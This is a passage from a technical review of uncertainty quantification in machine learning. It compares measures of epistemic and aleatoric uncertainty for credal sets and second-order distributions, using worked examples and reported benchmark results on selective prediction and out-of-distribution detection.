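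Measuring the credal width of only the most likely class can also miss epistemic uncertainty completely. Suppose the mass is 0.5 on A and 0.5 on "B or C". A is the most likely class, and its probability is exactly 0.5, so its credal width is zero. But B and C can each have any probability from 0 to 0.5. The entropy difference of this credal set is 0.5 bits, and the average width over all three classes is 0.33.

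## Is insensitivity to size a defect of the entropy measures?

Whether it is a mistake for a measure to give a small and a large credal set the same value depends on what the measure is for. Width and the generalized Hartley measure concern how imprecisely we know the probabilities. The entropy difference, as Hüllermeier and colleagues point out, concerns how uncertain we are about the amount of randomness in the outcome. Mutual information is the extra log loss a forecaster can expect from predicting the average of the candidate distributions when one of them is the true one.

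The tie between [0.5, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.6] is correct as a statement about randomness, because the wider interval adds probabilities but no new entropy values. The high value for [0, 0.2] is correct in the same sense, because the entropy of the outcome could be anywhere from 0 bits, if the outcome is certain, to 0.722 bits. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether any model could ever predict the case well. No model could for [0.4, 0.6], whatever the true probability is, but one might for [0, 0.2].

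Epistemic uncertainty, however, is uncertainty about the true probabilities, and [0.4, 0.6] leaves more of them open than [0.5, 0.6] does. A defender of the entropy difference as a measure of epistemic uncertainty has to show that the extra probabilities don't matter. The most promising way to show this is to ask how much loss results from not knowing the true probabilities.

### The cost of ignorance under three losses

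Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as the reduction in loss a forecaster would expect from learning the true distribution. They build on their earlier *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). A proper scoring rule is a loss function that forecasters minimise, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe, so a forecaster with a second-order distribution should predict its average. The expected loss of that prediction is the total uncertainty, the expected loss after learning the true distribution is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

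Under log loss, mutual information is the expected reduction in loss from knowing the true probability. Suppose an ensemble's two equally weighted members predict 0 and 0.2 for the positive class, so the forecaster predicts 0.1. If the true probability is 0, the forecaster loses 0.152 bits and an informed forecaster loses nothing. If it is 0.2, the forecaster loses 0.786 bits on average and an informed one 0.722, a difference of 0.064. The average reduction is 0.108 bits. For a second ensemble that predicts 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.029 bits.

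Location therefore matters for good reason if the loss is logarithmic. Log loss is the right loss for some purposes, such as data compression, where it is the number of bits needed to encode an outcome. A code designed for the wrong probability wastes more bits when the true probability is near 0 or 1 than when the same error is made near 0.5.

Other losses give other results for the same two ensembles:

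| Loss | Members 0 and 0.2 | Members 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in bits | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| Squared error, summed over both classes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Zero-one loss (1 for a wrong class, 0 for a right one) | 0 | 0.1 |

Under squared error, both ensembles get the same score because every member is 0.1 away from its ensemble's average. The dependence on location therefore comes from the loss, not from the use of a second-order distribution.

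The reason is the shape of the curve that gives an informed forecaster's expected loss for each true probability p. Epistemic uncertainty is the curve's height at the average prediction minus its average height at the members' predictions, so it is large where the curve bends sharply. For log loss, the curve is Shannon entropy, which bends most sharply near 0 and 1. For squared error, it is the parabola 2p(1 − p), which bends equally everywhere. For zero-one loss, it is two straight lines that meet at 0.5, so disagreement counts only if the members' predictions fall on both sides of 0.5.

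### Log loss does not justify the ties

The argument from log loss supports mutual information, but the entropy difference needs a separate check because a credal set has no weights for averaging. A natural substitute for the average is the worst case, where the forecaster chooses the prediction that minimizes the largest possible extra loss. For [0, 0.2] that prediction is 0.076, and the extra loss is 0.114 bits at either end of the interval and lower in between. By a standard result in information theory, 0.114 bits is also the highest mutual information that any weights on the interval can produce.

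| Interval | Width | Entropy difference | Worst-case extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.114 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 1 | 0.322 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra loss is about four times as high for [0.4, 0.6] as for [0.5, 0.6], and about three times as high for [0, 1] as for [0, 0.5], but the entropy difference is the same within each pair. Log loss therefore doesn't justify the insensitivity to size. It justifies some dependence on location, but much less than the entropy difference has. The extra loss for [0, 0.2] is 4 times that for [0.4, 0.6], while the entropy difference is 25 times as large.

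The entropy difference is not the same as the extra loss because it subtracts the entropies of two different distributions. For [0, 0.2], the upper entropy of 0.722 bits occurs at probability 0.2 and the lower entropy of 0 at probability 0. Someone who knew that the true probability was 0.2 would still lose 0.722 bits on average, so none of that loss comes from ignorance. The entropy difference compares two unavoidable losses, so it is a reasonable measure of uncertainty about randomness but a poor measure of the value of better knowledge.

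### When someone has to choose a class

Hüllermeier and colleagues object to the entropy difference from the opposite direction. They argue that the critical region in classification is around 0.5, where a small change in the probability can change the predicted class. An interval near 0 or 1 should suggest less uncertainty about the prediction than an equally long interval around 0.5, but the entropy difference assigns it more. They accept that the steepness of entropy near 0 and 1 may make sense in information theory, where rare events are critical.

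Zero-one loss agrees with them. In the ensemble that predicts 0 and 0.2, both members give the negative class the higher probability, so learning which member is right would not change the predicted class. In the other ensemble, it would change the predicted class half the time, and each change would reduce the probability of error by 0.2, which gives the average reduction of 0.1 in the table.

But zero-one loss depends only on the chosen class. If two members give the positive class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, they choose the same class, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though one probability is close to even and the other is close to certain. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be zero while a lot of uncertainty about the true distribution remains. This disagreement matters to a doctor who has to tell the patient the risk, though a doctor who only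 has to name the more likely diagnosis can ignore it.

The critical region is around 0.5 only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 0.1. The interval [0, 0.2] then leaves the decision open because it contains probabilities on both sides of 0.1, while every probability in [0.4, 0.6] favours treatment. No fixed dependence on location, whether it favours the ends or the middle, can therefore be right for every decision.

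### Whether location should matter at all

Wimmer and colleagues think that epistemic uncertainty should not depend on a distribution's location. They argue that if two second-order distributions have the same shape but different means, the learner is equally well informed in both cases. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* proves that the diameter meets the corresponding requirement for credal sets. Moving a set without changing its shape leaves all distances within it unchanged, so its diameter stays the same.

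Sensitivity to size is a natural requirement if epistemic uncertainty means imprecision. It is less convincing if epistemic uncertainty means a lack of data, because the same amount of data gives more precise estimates of a probability near 0 or 1. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads and sees 100 tosses. The posterior standard deviation is 0.049 after 50 heads and 0.031 after 90, but mutual information is 0.0070 bits in both cases. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance divided by p(1 − p), and the variance after n tosses is roughly p(1 − p)/n, so the p(1 − p) factors cancel.

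Equal spread and equal amounts of data are therefore different standards, and mutual information nearly meets the second in this example. This defence does not work for the entropy difference under the imprecise Dirichlet model, because the interval's width already depends only on the number of tosses, while the entropy difference also depends on the interval's location.

### Objections to width

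The first problem with width is that it does not show whether a decision is in doubt. For [0, 0.2], the answer "negative" is best throughout the interval, and the width gives only the range of that answer's probability of error. Like the entropy difference, width is a range of losses, some of which better knowledge could not prevent.

Width also does not depend on how many ensemble members make each prediction. Suppose nine members of one ensemble predict 0.5 and one predicts 0.9, while in another ensemble five predict 0.5 and five predict 0.9. The width is 0.4 for both ensembles, and the entropy difference is 0.531 bits for both. Mutual information weights each prediction by the number of members that make it, so it is 0.048 bits for the first ensemble and 0.147 bits for the second. A credal set does not include these weights, so the objection applies to every measure computed from the set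 alone. How serious the objection is depends on whether the weights are meaningful. If the members differ only in their random seeds, giving them equal weight is mostly a convention.

Extreme members can still distort distance measures more than entropy. In the earlier example of an ensemble with a faulty tenth member, the diameter was larger for the input on which the nine sound members were more confident. The entropy difference is 1.16 bits for that input and 1.58 bits for the other, so it ranks the two correctly. This result gives only limited support for the measure, because the faulty member makes the lower entropy zero in both cases, and the upper entropy differs because the sound members' predictions differ in randomness, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

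One strong argument for ignoring the decision is that the person measuring the uncertainty may not know what the decision will be. In any two-class problem with losses between 0 and 1, acting as if the midpoint of the interval were the true probability adds at most the interval's width to the expected loss, compared with knowing the true probability. This is because the midpoint is at most half the width from the truth, and moving the probability by that amount changes the difference in expected loss between two actions by at most twice as much. With zero-one loss, the extra expected loss can reach this limit of 0.2 for [0.4, 0.6] but is always zero for [0, 0.2]. Width is therefore an upper limit on the extra expected loss from not knowing the true probability for a broad range of decisions, though it can be far too high for a particular one.

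### Does total uncertainty split into two parts?

Both the entropy difference and mutual information assume that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Complete ignorance is the hardest case for this assumption because lower entropy, the aleatoric part for a credal set, is then zero, as the untested coin showed.

Wimmer and colleagues generalize this result. If total and epistemic uncertainty have the same maximum and both start there, aleatoric uncertainty must start at zero. An additive decomposition is then wrong for any process that involves randomness. One can avoid this conclusion by giving the parts different maxima, as in the two-class decomposition based on width, where the maximum is twice as high for epistemic uncertainty as for aleatoric uncertainty. One can also let epistemic uncertainty start below its maximum, as mutual information does.

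Mutual information avoids the zero, but the aleatoric part remains hard to interpret. Under an even spread of belief, the untested coin has 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. The true value is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. The 0.72 is an average over the learner's beliefs, not an upper or lower bound on the true value, and it will change as the learner sees more tosses.

Wimmer and colleagues found such changes in neural networks. They trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs, using between 1 and 100 percent of the training data. For each dataset they used an ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which samples ten networks around a single trained one. In three of the four combinations, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training data grew, although the images were no less noisy. Part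 of the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was evidently due to a lack of data.

More fundamentally, Hüllermeier and colleagues question whether it is meaningful to add the generalized Hartley measure to Shannon entropy, since the first describes imprecision in a probability and the second describes randomness in an outcome. They also interpret lower entropy as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, which explains why it can rise when a credal set shrinks. Such a rise is normal for a lower bound, which tightens as knowledge improves, although it would look like a flaw in a measure of uncertainty.

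### Aleatoric uncertainty as a set of values

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* drops additivity as a starting point and defines each kind of uncertainty separately. Each distribution in a credal set has its own aleatoric uncertainty, which under total variation is one minus its highest class probability. The aleatoric uncertainty of the credal set is the set of all these values. Since credal sets are convex, the values form an interval, and its two ends describe it completely:

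| Case | Interval for the probability | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | [0.5, 0.5] | exactly 0.5 |
| Untested coin | [0, 1] | 0 to 0.5 |
| Known two-headed coin | [1, 1] | exactly 0 |
| Narrow interval near 0 | [0, 0.2] | 0 to 0.2 |
| Narrow interval around 0.5 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.4 to 0.5 |

This solves the problem of complete ignorance, because the untested coin's aleatoric uncertainty is now unknown rather than zero. Enlarging a credal set can only widen the range, and no value in the range can exceed total uncertainty.

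The problem returns when users need to rank cases. For their experiments, González-García and colleagues rank cases by the lower end of the range and use the upper end only to break ties. By this rule, the untested coin has less aleatoric uncertainty than a coin known to land heads 99 percent of the time, because the untested coin's lower end is 0 and the other coin's is 0.01. They describe any such ranking as an additional choice, separate from the measurement. That seems right, but users who need one score per case still have to make that choice.

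### Additivity by definition

In loss-based accounts, additivity needs no defence because it follows from the definitions. The total is the expected loss without knowledge of the true distribution, the aleatoric part is the expected loss with it, and the epistemic part is the difference. For the untested coin with an even spread, the three losses give these values:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
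|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in bits | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Epistemic uncertainty makes up 28, 33 or 50 percent of the total, depending on the loss function. Each share measures how much of the expected loss the learner could avoid by finding out the truth, not how ignorant the learner is. On this view, it is no defect that a coin with either two heads or two tails has more epistemic uncertainty than the untested coin, because learning which it has would remove the whole loss.

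*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) keeps additivity but changes what the parts refer to. It starts from the cross-entropy between the predicting model and the true model, which equals the entropy of the predicting model plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true model. The entropy is the aleatoric part, so aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the predicting model rather than the world. The divergence is the epistemic part.

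Nobody knows the true model, so the measure requires a stand-in for it. Schweighofer and colleagues consider three choices for the predicting model (one given model, the average of all models, or a model drawn at random) and three for the stand-in (one reference model, the average, or every candidate in turn). The nine combinations include mutual information, which results when a random member predicts and the average stands in for the truth. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), four of the combinations give these values in bits:

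| Predicting model | Stand-in for the truth | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random member | Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Average | Every member in turn | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Random member | Every member in turn | 0.47 | 1.27 | 1.74 |

The first two rows have the same total uncertainty, but the epistemic share is zero in one and more than half in the other. They use the same ensemble and differ only in the assumption about which model predicts. The framework makes this assumption explicit, but it also shows that additivity alone barely constrains how much uncertainty is epistemic.

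Some of these measures are also extremely sensitive to location. For the members 0 and 0.2, taking each member in turn as the truth makes epistemic uncertainty infinite, because the average gives the positive class a probability of 0.1 and one of the supposed truths gives it a probability of 0. When the average or a random member predicts, the value is guaranteed to be finite only if the average stands in for the truth. Infinite values are possible because this cross-entropy averages over outcomes drawn from the predicting model, whereas ordinary log loss averages over outcomes drawn from the true one.

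### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the distinction altogether. They argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers have used them for, such as the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the entropy a model's predictions would have after unlimited training.

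They start from a decision and its loss, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any available action achieves under the model's current beliefs. If the action is to state a number and the loss is squared error, this is the variance. If the action is to state a distribution and the loss is logarithmic, it is Shannon entropy. Two people with the same beliefs but different decisions may therefore need different measures, as the tumour example also suggests.

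The reducible part of uncertainty is the expected fall in this quantity as the model receives unlimited new data, and the irreducible part is what remains. Both depend on the learning method and on how the data are collected, so a prediction alone does not determine them. For a single sequence of data, this quantity can rise. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees two heads in two tosses predicts heads with probability 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the coin is fair, more data will raise the entropy toward 1 bit.

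Mutual information only estimates this long-run fall, and the estimate can be poor. Entropy falls by 1 bit if an untested coin turns out to have two heads, and does not fall at all if the coin turns out to be fair. Mutual information is 0.28 bits in both cases, because it depends on the learner's beliefs, not on the actual coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in simulations with models simple enough for exact calculation. The estimates improved with more data, so they were least reliable when the learner knew little.

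In the active learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, mutual information selected more useful data, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall. They suggest that mutual information succeeded because it captures the short-run gain, which matters more to a learner that chooses a few labels at a time. In their simulations, it was a more accurate estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. They do not present this as a general result, but it fits the purpose for which Houlsby and colleagues introduced the measure.

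The decision-based account is also limited in practice because it requires a loss function. The developer of a general-purpose classifier may not know which decisions its users will face or how harmful their errors will be. Without that information, the developer can still use a credal set to describe what they know, but they cannot determine from it which uncertainties matter to the user.

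## Which measures do better at rejecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers cannot check estimates of epistemic uncertainty directly against ordinary test data, because the data includes labels but not true class probabilities. They instead test the measures on tasks where a good uncertainty score should help. The two most common are selective prediction, in which a model abstains on the cases it scores as most uncertain, and out-of-distribution detection, in which researchers use the score to distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't.

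### Accuracy–rejection curves

An accuracy–rejection curve shows how accuracy on the remaining test cases changes as researchers remove cases, starting with the most uncertain. Random removal leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so its curve is flat, while a useful uncertainty score produces a rising curve. The curve can also fall. In their paper on distributionally robust ensembles, Wang and colleagues tested one credal classifier on tissue images from unfamiliar scanners and found that its accuracy dropped as it rejected more images.

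The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Suppose a classifier gets four of five cases right. The area depends on where the score ranks the wrong one:

| Uncertainty of the wrong case | None rejected | One | Two | Three | Four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the five | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Lowest of the five | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 |
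| Random order, on average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The area also depends on the classifier's accuracy without rejection. If that accuracy is A, random rejection gives an area of A, and a perfect ranking of a large test set gives A(1 − ln A). At 95 percent accuracy these values are 0.95 and 0.9987, so a perfect uncertainty score improves the area by less than 0.05 over a random one. A more accurate model can also get a larger area than a less accurate one even if its uncertainty score is worse.

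To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy at each rejection rate by the largest gain possible. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) rescales a closely related area so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The simplest solution is to compare measures on the same predictions, so that accuracy without rejection is the same for all of them.

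Two curves can have the same area but different shapes. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* therefore adds a monotonicity ratio, the percentage of steps at which the curve does not fall. A low ratio means that rejecting more cases often makes the remaining predictions worse, which matters when choosing a rejection rate.

### AUROC

Researchers usually summarize out-of-distribution detection performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

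For example, suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, and the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Both summaries depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change them. Half the diameter of a credal set and its maximum mean imprecision in the total variation form therefore always get the same result. With two classes, the average interval width and the generalized Hartley measure also give this order, so all four measures get the same results on both tasks.

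### The random forest experiment of 2022

Hüllermeier and colleagues compared measures for credal sets on nine well-known two-class data sets. They trained random forests of 100 decision trees each. In each of 100 runs, they split the data at random into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, then averaged the resulting accuracy–rejection curves over all runs.

Hüllermeier and colleagues tested measures of aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. Most worked well, including upper entropy, lower entropy and interval width. Two measures, both computed by subtraction, gave curves visibly below the others: the entropy difference, used to measure epistemic uncertainty, and upper entropy minus the generalized Hartley measure, used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers compared the plots without numerical analysis, so the experiment shows which measures did worse but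 not by how much.

Simple intervals for the probability of the positive class suggest why the subtractions fail. The entropy difference is much larger for [0, 0.2] than for [0.4, 0.6], so a model that uses it abstains on [0, 0.2] first. But answering "negative" is wrong at most 20 percent of the time for [0, 0.2], while any fixed answer may be wrong up to 60 percent of the time for [0.4, 0.6]. Width ranks the two intervals equally, which is also not ideal but is less harmful.

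Upper entropy minus the Hartley measure fails differently because it subtracts the imprecision that makes a prediction risky. The interval [0.3, 0.7] gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, slightly less than the 0.61 of a precise prediction of 0.85. A model using this score would abstain on the precise prediction, which is right 85 percent of the time, before abstaining on the interval, which leaves open which class is more likely.

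Upper and lower entropy both did well on their own, so entropy itself was not the problem. The two-class decomposition based on width was the only one in the study whose total, aleatoric and epistemic parts all gave good curves.

### Results on 64 tabular data sets

González-García and colleagues ran a larger test with more than two classes. They used 64 tabular data sets from the KEEL repository, 59 with at most ten classes and five with more. For each data set they trained ten random forests with randomly chosen settings, took the convex hull of the ten predictions as the credal set, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. The forests chose a class by vote. The table gives the average area under the accuracy–rejection curve, multiplied by 100, and the monotonicity ratio in percent:

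| Uncertainty | Measure | Area, up to ten classes | Monotonicity ratio | Area, more than ten classes | Monotonicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Half the total variation diameter | 86.8 | 64.6 | 89.8 | 69.0 |
| Epistemic | Generalized Hartley measure | 87.1 | 65.9 | not computed | not computed |
| Epistemic | Entropy difference | 79.5 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 49.2 |
| Aleatoric | Total variation, lower end first | 89.2 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
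| Aleatoric | Lower entropy | 89.2 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Aleatoric | Upper entropy minus Hartley | 83.8 | 52.4 | not computed | not computed |
| Total | Total variation | 88.6 | 73.2 | 91.0 | 79.8 |
| Total | Upper entropy | 88.4 | 73.0 | 90.6 | 78.1 |

The measures obtained by subtraction again did worst. With the entropy difference, the curve fell at more than half of its steps. The diameter and the Hartley measure performed almost equally well, partly because many of the data sets have two classes, and the two measures rank cases identically when there are only two classes.

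The result for more than ten classes is less certain because it comes from only five data sets, and the areas for the entropy difference have a standard deviation of 11.3 across them. González-García and colleagues count a measure as tied with the best if its average is within one standard error, and the entropy difference fell outside that range by about a quarter of a point. This rule is crude because much of the variation comes from some data sets being harder than others for every measure. Comparing the measures within each data set would be more informative.

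Every epistemic measure was worse at rejecting errors than lower entropy, upper entropy and the total variation measures of aleatoric and total uncertainty, because many errors come from overlapping classes. If all ten forests give the positive class a probability of about 0.55, they hardly disagree, so epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, but the answer "positive" is still wrong about 45 percent of the time. A model that abstains only when its forests disagree will still answer in such cases.

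Paplhám and colleagues prove that, for a given predictor, the best order for rejection is by expected loss, which is the sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric measures did slightly better on the tabular data, although the theorem suggests that measures of total uncertainty should have an advantage. This is possible because the theorem concerns the true expected loss, whereas upper entropy and the total variation measure describe the worst distribution in the set, so a single poor forest can raise them.

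Hofman and colleagues add that the measure should match the loss used to judge the predictions. In their selective prediction experiments, total uncertainty worked best when they computed it with that loss.

### Running times

González-García and colleagues also timed each measure over the whole test set on a desktop processor. The average times in seconds were:

| Measure | Up to ten classes | More than ten classes |
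|---|---|---|
| Half the total variation diameter | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Generalized Hartley measure | 8.7 | not computed |
| Entropy difference | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Lower entropy | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Upper entropy | 9.3 | 11.7 |

Computing the upper entropy takes nearly all the time needed for the entropy difference, because the program has to search for the most uncertain mixture of members separately for each case.

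Wang and colleagues measured how long it takes to compute the entropy difference for image classifiers with five networks each. For box credal sets built from a deep ensemble, the computation took 124 seconds on a set of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.9 seconds for the networks to make the predictions. A method that uses the convex hull instead of a box took 308 seconds.

These times are partly due to the software, since both groups used general-purpose optimisation. For box credal sets, the water-filling procedure and the algorithms of Vu and colleagues find upper entropy much faster. There is no comparable speed-up for the Hartley measure on general credal sets.

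The entropy difference is still popular. Chau and colleagues say this is because it is simple and splits total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It is simple to define, but computing it with a general-purpose solver may take longer than making the prediction.

### Six measures on the same predictions

Comparisons of credal sets with second-order distributions often use different models for each, so a better result may come from a better model. In their comparison, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by building both from the same predictions. The second-order distribution gave each prediction equal weight, and the credal set was the box around them. The predicted class always came from the average prediction, so every measure had the same accuracy when no inputs were rejected.

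They used six model families. Three were a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks, a Bayesian network and a network with random dropout, and the last two supplied ten sampled predictions each. The other three were cheaper kinds of ensemble with four members. Wang and colleagues trained every model ten times on each of five image collections:

- Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five medical centres, which a classifier sorts into two classes.
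- SeaShip contains six types of ship.
- CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- Fashion-MNIST contains grey images of clothing in ten classes.
- SVHN contains the ten digits, photographed on house numbers.

Of the six measures, the entropy difference, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision apply to credal sets, while mutual information, label-wise variance and a Wasserstein distance apply to second-order distributions. Label-wise variance is the variance of the members' predictions for each class, summed over the classes, and is the squared-error counterpart of mutual information.

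The Wasserstein measure is the total distance the members' predictions would have to move to agree on one distribution:

$$W = \min_{q}\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k} \left|p^{(m)}_k - q_k\right|.$$

With two classes, the q that minimizes the total distance to the members' predictions is their median. The total distance is 0.2 for predictions of 0 and 0.2, and also for 0.4 and 0.6, so shifting all predictions equally doesn't change the measure. Unlike interval width, the measure also depends on how many members make each prediction. If nine members predict 0.5 and one predicts 0.9, the total distance is 0.4. If five predict 0.5 and five predict 0.9, it is 2, although the interval is the same.

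### Small gaps in selective prediction

The average areas under the accuracy–rejection curve, over all model families and runs, were:

| Test images | Mutual information | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Generalized Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, familiar scanners | 0.9602 | 0.9633 | 0.9594 | 0.9633 | 0.9633 |
| Camelyon17, new scanners | 0.9637 | 0.9683 | 0.9613 | 0.9680 | 0.9680 |
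| SeaShip | 0.9887 | 0.9904 | 0.9848 | 0.9903 | 0.9901 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9807 | 0.9823 | 0.9764 | 0.9822 | 0.9819 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.9901 | 0.9912 | 0.9874 | 0.9912 | 0.9911 |
| SVHN | 0.9950 | 0.9953 | 0.9944 | 0.9953 | 0.9953 |

The entropy difference came last in every row, but the best and worst measures never differed by more than 0.007. Wang and colleagues explain that the measures often reject mostly the same images, and that the models were already accurate, which left little room for improvement. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, a gap of 0.006, as on CIFAR-10, is about an eighth of the available range.

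Small gaps between measures can still be consistent across runs. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of measures across the ten runs with a statistical test at the 5 percent level, giving a measure one point for each significant win and subtracting one for each significant loss. With five other measures and six model families, a measure's total can range from −30 to 30. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein distance scored 28, the Hartley measure 20, mutual information −18 and the entropy difference −30, which means the entropy difference lost significantly to every other measure in every model family.

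The gap was wider for weaker models. For the Bayesian network on SeaShip, the area was 0.948 with the entropy difference and 0.968 with either the Wasserstein distance or the Hartley measure.

### Larger gaps in out-of-distribution detection

For detection, Wang and colleagues used images from other collections as the unfamiliar inputs, and in one test they used ship images with added noise, frost, fog or raindrops. The average AUROC values were:

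| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Generalized Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip | Ships from other collections | 0.8694 | 0.8822 | 0.8516 | 0.8856 | 0.8768 |
| SeaShip | Corrupted ship images | 0.8250 | 0.8512 | 0.7929 | 0.8561 | 0.8460 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.7657 | 0.8174 | 0.7797 | 0.8303 | 0.8038 |
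| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.8639 | 0.8731 | 0.8744 | 0.8801 | 0.8630 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 0.9148 | 0.9323 | 0.9215 | 0.9414 | 0.9272 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.9074 | 0.9126 | 0.9306 | 0.9173 | 0.9094 |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 0.9704 | 0.9704 | 0.9649 | 0.9741 | 0.9665 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.9765 | 0.9769 | 0.9653 | 0.9806 | 0.9730 |

The Hartley measure came first in seven of the eight tests, and the difference between best and worst reached 0.065. None of these collections has more than ten classes, so the Hartley measure was practical to compute. Maximum mean imprecision, which is practical for more classes, did noticeably worse than the Hartley measure in these tests, though the two were nearly equal in selective prediction. This is possibly because maximum mean imprecision depends only on the widest probability interval for any event, while the Hartley measure also rises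 when more classes remain possible.

The entropy difference sometimes did well. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on Fashion-MNIST, it came second on average score, with 0.8744 against 0.8801 for the Hartley measure. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two datasets, it came first, with 0.9306 against 0.9173, and its tally of significant wins and losses was 29 out of a possible 30. They fairly conclude that it performs poorly in most settings, but these exceptions are too consistent to dismiss as noise.

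The entropy difference also did better in the paper on distributionally robust ensembles. Wang and colleagues trained twenty networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, as the unfamiliar images. For the same networks, the AUROC was 0.925 with the entropy difference and 0.916 with mutual information.

### The measure matters as well as the representation

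The Wasserstein distance and mutual information use the same predictions with the same weights, so any difference between their scores comes from the measure. The Wasserstein distance had the higher average in 13 of the 14 tests and tied in the other. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar images, it scored 0.817, against 0.766 for mutual information. The choice of measure mattered about as much for credal sets in the same test, where the Hartley measure scored 0.830 and the entropy difference 0.780.

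By contrast, the best measure for credal sets was only 0.013 ahead of the best one for second-order distributions. Credal sets would seem much better if mutual information were compared with the Hartley measure, and much worse if the Wasserstein distance were compared with the entropy difference. These differences come largely from the choice of measure, not from the representation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the entropy difference to its insensitivity to size. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because mutual information does not have this flaw and still had the second-lowest average in all six tests of selective prediction.

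Dependence on location is a more likely cause, because both measures give extra weight to disagreement near certainty. Label-wise variance allows a fairly direct check, since for two classes it is roughly mutual information without the location-dependent factor. It beat mutual information in all six selective prediction tests, by up to 0.003, but mutual information did better in six of the eight out-of-distribution detection tests, by up to 0.017.

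This pattern makes sense if ambiguous but familiar images matter in both tasks. A model should abstain on an image that could be a cat or a dog, because it will often be wrong, but it should not flag the image as unfamiliar if it has seen many like it. Disagreement among low-confidence predictions adds little to an entropy-based score, which is a disadvantage for rejection but may prevent false alarms in detection. This is only a conjecture, and it does not explain why the entropy difference did so badly on ships.

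Hofman and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. Among the epistemic measures they derived from different losses, mutual information identified unfamiliar inputs most reliably. This does not conflict with the success of the Wasserstein distance, because they were comparing losses.

How the credal set is built also affects the result. In the paper on distributionally robust ensembles, the entropy difference detected unfamiliar images better with the box than with the convex hull, for every ensemble size and dataset tested. With five networks and Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images, it scored 0.951 with the box and 0.941 with the hull. The box summarizes the networks' predictions less faithfully, but it grew more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

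Training can matter more than any of these choices. For deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, mutual information scored 0.782 in the comparative study, which used five networks, and 0.948 in the paper on distributionally robust ensembles, which used twenty networks and a different training procedure. Changing the measure never made as large a difference in the comparative study.

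### What these tasks can show about epistemic uncertainty

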